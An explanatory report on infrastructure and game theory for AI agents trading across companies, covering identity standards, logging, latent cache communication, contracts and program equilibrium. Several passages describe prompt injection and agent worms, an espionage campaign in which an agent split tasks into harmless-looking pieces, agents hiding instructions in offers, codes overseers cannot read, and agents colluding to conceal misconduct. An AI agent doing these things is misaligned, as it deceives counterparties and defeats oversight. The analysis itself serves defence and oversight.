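The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may make it harder to reconstruct a deal. It no longer gives a series of requests a common session number, so investigators need another way to tell which requests belong together. MCP's guidance for developers who need continuity is to create an explicit reference that the model passes along with each request. Investigators could use this reference if the log includes it. The new version also phases out MCP's built-in logging feature, although the feature will keep working for at least a year.

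### Official standards for agents

In the United States, NIST has taken the lead on official standards for agents, and it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies and researchers how existing identity standards should apply to agents. Around 650 replies arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents wanted to extend current standards than to design new ones. Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature by the time his team starts this kind of work.

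NIST followed up with posts setting out its own position. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents should have the same identity foundations that people and ordinary software already have. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) presented ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter and that would reveal any tampering.

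The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. This matters for the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks an agent that has it into misusing it. For example, the mill's agent might persuade the hotel's agent to send it a list of other suppliers' prices. Persuasion is enough if the hotel's agent decides for itself what it may disclose, but it has no effect if a fixed rule outside the model makes that decision.

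NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. At the end of 2026, two companies can connect their agents using published protocols, but much of the official guidance on whom to trust is still at the planning stage.

### Attribution, interaction and response

Chan and colleagues give a longer list of what agents will need, grouped into three functions: attributing actions and properties to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. The examples in the right-hand column apply their categories to buying sheets.

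| Function | Infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the hotel's agent to the hotel group as a legal entity |
| Attribution | Certification | An auditor confirms which tools the agent can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Each running copy of the agent has its own identifier, with its certificates attached |
| Interaction | Agent channels | The mill separates traffic from agents and traffic from human customers |
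| Interaction | Oversight layers | An unusual order waits until a manager approves it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Both agents use the same rules for addresses and messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | A third party holds the payment until the sheets arrive |
| Response | Incident reporting | The mill's agent reports a suspicious message from the hotel's agent |
| Response | Rollbacks | The hotel group reverses an order that its agent placed by mistake |

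Unlike an ordinary login credential, which usually works for only one service, an agent ID could link an agent's actions at several companies. It could also link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, one agent split the work into harmless-looking pieces for others. Such links might have helped investigators connect those pieces.

However, the hackers would almost certainly not have joined such a scheme voluntarily, so it would work only if services turned away agents without IDs. Chan and colleagues point out that this is difficult for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no IDs and can be hard to tell apart from agents.

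Certificates have a poor precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, which Chan and colleagues treat as a case of adverse selection. Presumably sites with something to hide had more reason to get a certificate, so a lax certifier attracted them. A certifier of agents could have the same problem, especially since nobody yet knows how to guarantee most of the properties that a buyer would care about.

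*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the response functions, which detect and remedy harmful behaviour, are less mature than the rest. Both tasks are harder when the agents have different owners. The hotel group can't see what its agent's messages did inside the mill's systems, so the mill has to tell it. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report other agents, including those that run on a private computer where no company can monitor them. But agents could also file many convincing false reports, which someone would have to filter out.

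Rollbacks have drawbacks too. A mill that expects some orders to disappear can't plan its production, and an owner who can always reverse a mistake has less reason to prevent one.

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near-miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition.

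Suppose the hotel's agent, on its own initiative and against the hotel group's rules, hides instructions in an offer, and the mill's agent follows the instructions and sells at a loss. The hotel group has had a control incident, but the mill, which lost the money, has had at most an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This distinction makes sense for finding out which agent misbehaved, but practices for the hotel group do little for the mill. Parnes (2026) complains more broadly, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

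### Messages that people can and cannot read

All of these records are useful only if somebody can read the messages. Current agents mostly write in ordinary language, which is flexible and easy for their owners to check. It is also often vague, and it is slow because the model produces text one token at a time. Agents can agree in plain language to switch to a structured format with fields for quantity, price and delivery date. The hotel group's manager can still read such a message, and a simple program can check that the price is below $14.

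Agents that learn to communicate during training often develop codes that are much less readable. According to Akbir's summary of the research, these codes rarely resemble human language, and people largely cannot interpret them. New codes could also develop inside ordinary-looking text. An overseer might notice that the messages had begun to carry more information but be unable to tell what it was. Someone monitoring only the hotel's agent would also have only half of the conversation.

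A third option is to send part of the model's internal state instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods for sharing different kinds of state, the most direct of which uses the key–value cache. As a language model reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. It stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. A second model that receives this cache can continue as if it had read the same text.

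*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a neural network that translates one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. Pairs of models were reportedly about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate this way than when they exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast on average. The method requires both models to have the same context, which a buyer and a seller rarely have. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes a much smaller translator that passes on a summary of what the other model lacks. In early experiments with models that had different contexts, it was 8.5 times as fast as text.

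It is less clear that the cache's content produces the gains in accuracy. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiving model a cache from a different question. They began with LatentMAS, a system in which copies of the same model exchange caches and whose creators report a 2.8% gain over text. On standard tests of mathematics and science, the swap changed the main models' accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a well-formed cache, regardless of its content.

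The receiver could have answered these questions alone. Cheng and colleagues also made up puzzles in which only the sender saw the necessary facts, four pairs of invented words. One model answered all 1,500 puzzles correctly with the right cache and about 24% with a cache that contained no useful facts, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options. So LatentMAS can transmit information when the receiver needs it. The translator released with *Cache-to-Cache* showed no detectable transfer in the same kind of test, which casts some doubt on whether its reported gains come from communication.

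Agents with different owners could benefit from exchanging caches because each usually has information that the other lacks, but the hotel group would be unwise to do it. If the cache covers the agent's whole context, it includes the instruction to pay at most $14, and the mill's agent could continue as if it had read that instruction itself. To keep the price limit secret, the hotel group would have to remove it from numbers that it can't read. A firm that rents its model over the internet also normally has no access to the cache.

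Cheng and colleagues note that when one model sends another a cache, the exchange leaves nothing that a person can read directly. The owner could ask the receiving model what the cache contained, but would have to rely on its answer. Some systems send ordinary text along with the cache, which helps only if the text matches the cache. If the hotel and the mill later went to court over the deal, neither could show the judge what their agents had told each other.

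### How a bad message spreads

A language model receives instructions and information in the same form, so a message from a stranger can change an agent's actions as well as the information it works from. If the agent repeats the message in a summary, a shared file or an email to another agent, the next agent may act on it too. Researchers have built text and image worms that spread between agents this way.

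A false statement can spread without any hidden instructions. The mill's agent might wrongly report that a common dye is now illegal. The hotel group's forty purchasing agents might pass this on to other suppliers, who then cancel orders with their own dye makers. This could happen even if every message carried a valid signature and every agent after the first were honest.

Cheng and colleagues measured how readily a model accepts information it should reject. When they gave it the cache from a different puzzle, about 64% of its answers matched that puzzle's answer, compared with 21% to 23% in a control condition. Its accuracy fell to about 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The test was a single exchange with no attacker. The model also had to choose one of four answers, so a real agent that could ask for clarification might do better.

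The rate at which agents accept a false message helps determine whether it spreads, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each deceived agent passes the message to two agents that haven't seen it, and 64% of them believe it and pass it on. Each deceived agent then deceives 1.28 others on average, so one deceived agent at the start leads to about twelve newly deceived agents in the tenth round. If every receiver had a check that caught half of the false messages, the average would fall to 0.64 and the message would die out. An imperfect check is enough if it brings the average below one, and reducing the number of contacts has the same effect.

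A receiver could catch the kind of error that Cheng and colleagues introduced by checking that each message answers the question it asked. For instance, it could attach a unique reference to each request and reject replies that lack it. *KVMARK* (2026) addresses a related problem by adding a fragile watermark to a cache, so that the receiver can detect whether anyone altered it in transit. Neither check would stop a sender from deliberately giving a false answer to the question it was asked.

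*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies that harder case by dividing the evidence for a question among several specialist agents, some of them malicious, and examining ways to filter or combine their caches. Any method that compares sources needs several independent ones. The hotel group could ask three other mills about the dye, but they couldn't tell it how many sheets this mill has in stock.

When checks fail, the remaining option is to contain the damage. If the mill keeps agents on a separate channel, it can shut that channel during an outbreak and still serve human customers. Whoever runs the messaging system could also withdraw infected messages. Both measures work less well if many agents use the ordinary website instead, which will become easier as they get better at using software made for people.

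### What identity and logging cost

Measures that make agents traceable also make their users traceable. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing. Attackers could use a leaked log to find out which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit, and then plant malicious text on those sites. A log of the hotel group's negotiations would also be useful to its competitors.

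Identity binding does not require a public name. A trusted intermediary could hold the hotel group's details and release them only under certain conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Or a credential could prove only that some real person is responsible for the agent. Relying on an intermediary gives it a great deal of power. The credential protects privacy better but is less useful to a mill that wants to collect a debt.

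Identity systems are most useful when everyone uses the same one, which favours large companies. Chan and colleagues observe that Google launched A2A with several big enterprises, and that a lesser-known developer might fail to compete even if its design were better. A dominant company could also make its agents' reputations useless elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Exchanging caches could concentrate the market further, because without a translator it works only between compatible models, so agents from the most popular model family would have the most partners.

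Open protocols reduce this risk but don't remove it. Small developers still have to keep up with changes, and the maintainers of Model Context Protocol acknowledge that the July release will mean extra work for some developers. They now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. Certification may be a bigger barrier. If large buyers deal only with certified agents, a small mill that runs its own modified model may have to pay for an audit that a customer of a major developer gets as part of the service.

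A bad standard could also last a long time. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send traffic, and it does not verify what they claim. In 2008 a provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally brought the site down worldwide. A version with verification exists, but providers have been slow to adopt it, partly because it helps only once enough others have adopted it.

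This is a reason to build verification into agent protocols early, but not to demand full identification for every exchange. NIST expects organisations to apply its principles according to the risk of the transaction. The mill could quote a price to an anonymous agent and verify the company behind it only before shipping $115,000 worth of sheets on thirty days' credit. A new buyer without certificates could build up a record by paying in advance for a few small orders.

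## Promises, contracts and private information

Even after the mill knows whom the hotel's agent represents, it can't inspect that agent, and the hotel can't inspect the mill's. Each has only the other's messages to go on. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and bind nobody, which describes most of what negotiating agents write to each other. Whether cheap talk helps depends mainly on whether the sender could gain from lying.

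### What talk can settle

Suppose the mill can deliver on Tuesday or Thursday, and the hotel needs staff at the loading bay on the same day. Each side gets 1 if they choose the same day and 0 if they don't. In this pure coordination game, two agents that pick at random without exchanging messages will match half the time. If the mill's agent writes "Tuesday" and the hotel's agent believes it, both do best to choose Tuesday. The mill's agent has no reason to write "Tuesday" and plan for Thursday, because it would lose its own payoff too. The hotel's agent can therefore believe the message even though nothing enforces it.

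In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a promise doesn't change the incentive to cheat. As before, each side gets 2 if both honour the deal and 0 if both cheat; if only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Even if the hotel's agent promises to pay in full, the hotel still gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the mill does.

The mill also learns nothing from the promise. An honest hotel gains 3 if the mill trusts it (2 instead of −1), and a dishonest hotel also gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so both would make the same promise.

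*CoopEval*, the 2026 comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, mentions two other devices that fail for the same reason. In the first, an outside party recommends an action to each player but can't make them follow it. In the second, one player binds itself to an action and the other player sees this before moving. If the hotel irrevocably commits to pay, the mill still gets 3 by sending thin cloth and only 2 by sending good cloth. An unbreakable promise therefore helps here only if it is conditional on the mill sending good cloth.

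### Adding an enforcer

A contract can supply that condition if someone enforces it. Suppose a court fines any side that cheats while the other honours the deal, and call the fine *f*. The payoffs become:

| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 − *f* |
| Hotel defects | 3 − *f*, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the mill cooperates, the hotel gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting. Cooperation is stable when 2 is greater than 3 − *f*, so the fine must exceed 1, which is what the hotel would gain by defecting without a fine. The fine can therefore be smaller than the 3 that the mill would lose. If the contract works, nobody pays the fine.

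Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under this contract, because nobody pays a fine when both cheat and a side that switches to cooperation drops to −1. Two agents that expect each other to cheat could remain stuck there. The contract can prevent this by giving the fine to the victim. If *f* exceeds 1, the hotel then gets more by cooperating with a cheat (−1 + *f*) than by cheating too (0), and cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

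All of this assumes the court notices every breach. If it catches a lone cheat only a quarter of the time, the average penalty is *f*/4, so the fine must exceed 4. Thin cloth that looks right on arrival is a problem because the breach is hard to notice. Good records of what each agent promised and did make breaches easier to catch, so smaller fines are enough.

A mediator can achieve the same result without fines. It announces in advance that it will cooperate on behalf of both sides if both delegate their decisions to it, and defect on behalf of the delegating side if only one does. If the mill delegates, the hotel gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by acting for itself. If the mill acts for itself, the hotel gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. The hotel therefore never does worse by delegating.

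These ideas long predate AI agents. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) traces them to work by Moulin and Vial (1978) and Kalai (1981), in which players could delegate to a mediator or make binding announcements before the game. If the third party is a court, it has to find out what happened and collect money afterwards. A mediator instead needs control over both the hotel's payment and the mill's sheets, which a trading platform might have.

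Neither device distinguishes between good and bad cooperation. Two agents that should report each other's misconduct can face the same payoffs as the hotel and the mill, with silence counting as cooperation. If they could sign an enforceable contract under which a lone informer pays the other agent more than 1, both would stay silent. *CoopEval* warns that its methods could support collusion.

### How the mechanisms worked with language models

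*CoopEval* tested four kinds of mechanism:

- Repetition. The same players meet again and again, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's record. In an extended version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation. Players can delegate their move to a mediator whose plan is public.
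- Contracts. Players can agree to payments between them that depend on what each one does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes went into effect. A contract also needed every player's signature.

One of the four social dilemmas was a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and each does better by slightly undercutting the other, until both reach 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

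The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all from 2025 or earlier. The experimenters instructed the models to maximise their own points and left the names of the games out of the prompts to make the models less likely to recall a textbook answer. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

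The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% is what they would get if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The averages come from *CoopEval*, and the figures for single games are its raw scores converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
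|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Such large differences surprised the experimenters, because they had proved that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. But the proof doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one where everyone defects throughout and rejects every contract.

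Repetition worked well in the two simplest games but much worse in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In those two, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

Reputation was the clearest failure. Models usually defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They cooperated less when they had more information about a partner's past, and when the game was more likely to continue, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. These results cast doubt on the idea that a new buyer can earn trust by building up a record. However, the models had to interpret raw histories, and a rating system with explicit rules about what counts as bad behaviour might work better.

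With mediators and contracts, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, did not reliably delegate even to the winning mediator, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was always better but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. For every model except Claude, between a third and a half of the contracts it wrote for the trust game failed to make cooperation stable. In a simpler coordination game used as a baseline, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated.

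A contract can also be a bad deal for someone who signs it. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Its score varied widely between runs, but *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes overly nice when contracts are available.

The experimenters also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models scored best. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the share of the possible gain from cooperation that agents achieved rose to at least 99% as low-scoring models lost their users. Without a mechanism, it fell to 2%. This supports the view that the mechanisms give selfish agents a reason to cooperate and don't just rely on some models being nice.

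The figure for contracts is probably still too optimistic as a guide to real commerce. Payments in *CoopEval* were automatic, so a model that had signed could not refuse to pay. The experiment measured whether models can write and accept a good contract, but it gives little evidence of whether they would keep one. In Sajja and Zimmermann's tests, agents had to carry out their own contracts and frequently broke them.

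### Why a deal can fail when both sides would gain

The players in *CoopEval* knew each other's payoffs. In a negotiation, each side usually hides the figure that matters most.

Suppose the mill will accept anything above $9 a sheet and makes one final offer. It knows that the hotel group's ceiling is either $14 or $10, and thinks both equally likely. If it asks for $10, the hotel accepts either way and the mill gains $1 a sheet. If it asks for $14, the hotel accepts only if its ceiling is $14, so the mill gains $5 half the time, or $2.50 on average. The mill should therefore ask for $14. But if the ceiling is $10, there is no deal, although any price between $9 and $10 would have suited both sides. On an order of 10,000 sheets, they miss out on a combined gain of $10,000.

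Neither side has made a mistake. The mill should take this gamble whenever it thinks the chance that the hotel group has the higher ceiling is above one in five. A hotel group with the lower ceiling could say so, but one with the higher ceiling would say the same thing to save $4 a sheet. The mill could also offer $10 after a refusal, but a hotel group that expected this would refuse the first offer whatever its ceiling.

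The hotel would have the same problem if it made the offer and didn't know the mill's minimum. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's value for the trade, or whether a deal is possible, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A little evidence suggests that training agents to bargain can make the problem worse. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent trained by trial and error reached agreement with people less often than one trained to imitate people.

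### When capable agents would still fight

The same logic applies to wars, strikes and lawsuits, where failure can do much more harm. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply it to AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) in their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, they define costly conflict as an outcome that every side likes less than some other possible outcome. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, they argue that even agents that perfectly maximise their expected payoffs may not avoid it.

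One cause is private information that an agent has a reason to hide, such as the hotel's ceiling. Another is that agents can't make binding commitments, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or when a country attacks a rising neighbour now because the neighbour can't commit to not exploiting its future strength.

Agents can also make incompatible commitments. Suppose the hotel group irrevocably instructs its agent never to pay more than $11, and the mill irrevocably instructs its own never to accept less than $12. They will not trade, even if they later learn that the hotel group's real limit was $14 and the mill's was $9. Better disclosure doesn't solve this if each side has to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

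Advanced AI systems may be much better than people at proving things about themselves. They could let a counterpart inspect copies of them, or jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why this might not happen in time. Designing a more transparent successor might be slow, and an agent that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. Agents might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other. And for very complex agents, there may be no short proof of how willing they are to fight, so a counterpart might have to simulate what they would do, which would take a lot of computation.

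They also doubt that partial progress is always good. For example, if agents' commitments become somewhat more credible, agents may be more tempted to make threats and then have to carry them out more often.

Finally, an agent might not mind conflict. A spiteful agent values harm to its opponent, so it loses less by fighting. Clifton and colleagues think extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite would make each of the other problems worse. Developers could create spite by accident if they select agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute terms.

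These arguments are theoretical and assume idealised agents, which current language models resemble only loosely. The arguments about private information fit Anthropic's turf war quite well, since the agents there reached truces once they understood each other's orders. But those agents had nothing to lose by explaining themselves, while an agent with a price ceiling could get a worse deal by revealing it.

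### Revealing information on conditions

If an agent can prove what it knows, other agents can learn from its silence. A hotel group with a $10 ceiling has nothing to lose by proving it, since otherwise the mill may ask for $14. The mill can then infer that a hotel group that refuses to show its ceiling has the higher one. Economists call this unraveling, and under some conditions it leads agents to reveal all their private information voluntarily.

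Unraveling prevents failed deals, but it can leave the party that would rather not disclose with a worse price. Suppose the mill thinks there is only a 10% chance that the ceiling is $14. If nobody can prove anything, it asks for $10 to be safe, and a hotel group with the higher ceiling saves $4 a sheet. If proof is possible, the mill correctly infers the higher ceiling from that group's silence and asks for $14. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a general version of this situation, in which a party that learns the other's information sets terms the other is barely willing to accept. It finds that, in some equilibria, a party with evidence to show can be worse off than if it had none.

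Unraveling can also fail altogether, because proof of one fact may expose another. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. If country 2 lets inspectors see its army, they will also find the weak point.

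An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gives the conditions under which this leads to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.3, and neither will accept less. Say country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.7, it avoids war and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.1 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.34. Because this is more than 0.3, country 1 makes the low offer, and goes to war if country 2 is strong.

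A strong country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength and receive an offer of 0.7. But that is no more than it expects from war, and the inspection would reveal its weak point, which country 1 would then attack. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that both would prefer to avoid.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 first commits to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong country 2 a 0.8 share of the territory and a weak one 0.4. Each type of country 2 then gets 0.1 more than before, and country 1's expected payoff rises from 0.34 to 0.36.

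In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player chooses a commitment device, a rule that determines what the player does and to whom it reveals its private information. The rule can depend on the other players' devices. If all the devices fit the agreement, the players reveal their information to each other and carry out the agreed actions. If one player uses a different device, the others punish it and withhold their information, because a player that knew everything about the others might be able to escape the punishment.

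They prove that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. The players don't need a mediator, and an agreement can work even if a player would like to lie about its strength, because the devices reveal either the truth or nothing.

The assumptions are demanding:

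- Players can prove what they reveal and can't fake it.
- Each player's commitment is binding, and the other players' devices can respond to it.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is, for instance that country 2 is strong.
- The players can all see a shared random signal, which they need for agreements that involve a lottery.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor AI systems meet this standard, and present the model as an ideal to aim for. The model also doesn't specify which agreement the players should choose. If many splits are efficient and each side insists on a different one, their commitments will again be incompatible. Agents from different developers may not be able to verify each other's devices unless the developers coordinate in advance.

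The simplest devices cooperate only with exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible version from programs that read each other's code. These programs occasionally cooperate or disclose private information unconditionally to avoid an endless loop. If they do so 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

### Showing an overseer and showing a rival

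This scheme has a further problem when an agent proves its commitment by letting its counterpart read its code, because that code may also contain the secret. The counterpart could then learn the secret without revealing anything in return. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* raises the same concern about neural networks, where the parameters that produce a commitment may be impossible to separate from those that hold exploitable information.

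If the mill's agent had read the hotel group's price ceiling and got $13.99 a sheet instead of $11.50, the hotel group would have paid $24,900 more. This could happen even if the hotel's agent worked correctly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs behaved deceptively as well as cooperatively.

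If an auditor reads the same ceiling, the price doesn't change, because the auditor isn't buying or selling sheets. The auditor also has to know the real ceiling to check whether the hotel's agent lied when it called $10 its final offer, whereas the mill only needs evidence that the hotel group will pay. A good design might therefore give an overseer broad access and give the other party proof of only a few specific facts.

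DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways to limit what a rival sees. Developers could build agents in modules, so that an agent can show the code for its strategy without showing the code that holds its private information. Or each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report back only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. If the country with the weak point could have proved its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not have needed conditional disclosure. Better ways to prove one fact without revealing others would therefore make conditional disclosure, which is more demanding, less necessary.

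Giving overseers access is risky because an auditor that knows both the $14 ceiling and the $9 minimum is worth bribing or hacking. The secure box protects the agents' secrets from each other, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposal gives the owners no way to see what happens inside. The hotel group would learn what its agent's copy reported, but would have to trust that the two copies had not agreed on anything else.

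## Agents that can read each other's source code

Boxed copies that read each other in full resemble a case that game theorists have studied for two decades. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects on its player's behalf. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

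Suppose the mill submits CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If the hotel group also submits CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If the hotel group submits anything else, the mill's program defects, and the hotel group gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. The hotel group does best by submitting CliqueBot, and the same goes for the mill. The payoffs are the same as before, and there is no court to impose a fine. Cooperation is stable because a player can't cheat without changing its program, and that change makes the other program defect.

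CliqueBot is easy to write but fragile. If the two firms wrote their versions independently, the programs would probably differ by a variable name or an extra space, and both would defect. The firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and whenever one firm fixed a bug, cooperation would stop until the other made the same fix. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written.

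### Cooperation by proof

One approach is to have the programs prove theorems about each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to get programs with different source code to cooperate, assuming the programs had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* programs whose search time is limited.

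Their main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length of *k* symbols for one that shows the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless regress that no proof of limited length could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the program would defect.

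The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the two copies cooperate. The condition holds because of how DupocBot works: if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both copies find it and cooperate. The rest of the argument has four steps:

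1. Write a sentence, *L*, which says "If *L* has a proof, then the two copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof that the copies cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that the copies cooperate, they find it and do so. Therefore, if *L* has a proof, the copies cooperate. This is exactly what *L* says, so the argument so far is a proof of *L*.
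4. Since *L* has a proof, it follows from *L* that the copies cooperate. The whole argument is now a proof of cooperation, which each copy can find.

The argument avoids the regress because it doesn't require working through what one copy proves about what the other proves. The proof must also fit within *k* symbols, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that it does once *k* is large enough.

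The same steps don't show that two copies of DupocBot defect, because nothing in DupocBot's code makes it defect when it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot does have code like that, since it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot because it cooperates with programs it can't analyse. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. If they let each other see how they work, each might become confident that the other was about to defect, and therefore defect itself.

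DupocBot can cooperate with many programs that are not copies of it, but only if their cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. The paper's simple version is also extremely slow because it searches for a proof by going through all possible strings in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues point out that trying the expected proof first could let the programs finish in a fraction of a second. They left open the problem of making this work on an ordinary computer for programs that differ from each other.

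### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate the other program and copy its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies the result.

Suppose both firms submit this program with ε set to 0.1. The mill's program usually simulates the hotel's program, which usually simulates the mill's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a one in ten chance of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. A chain therefore contains ten programs on average, and the chance that it contains more than fifty is about 0.5%. The program before the last one copies its cooperation, and each earlier program does the same, so the two firms' programs always cooperate.

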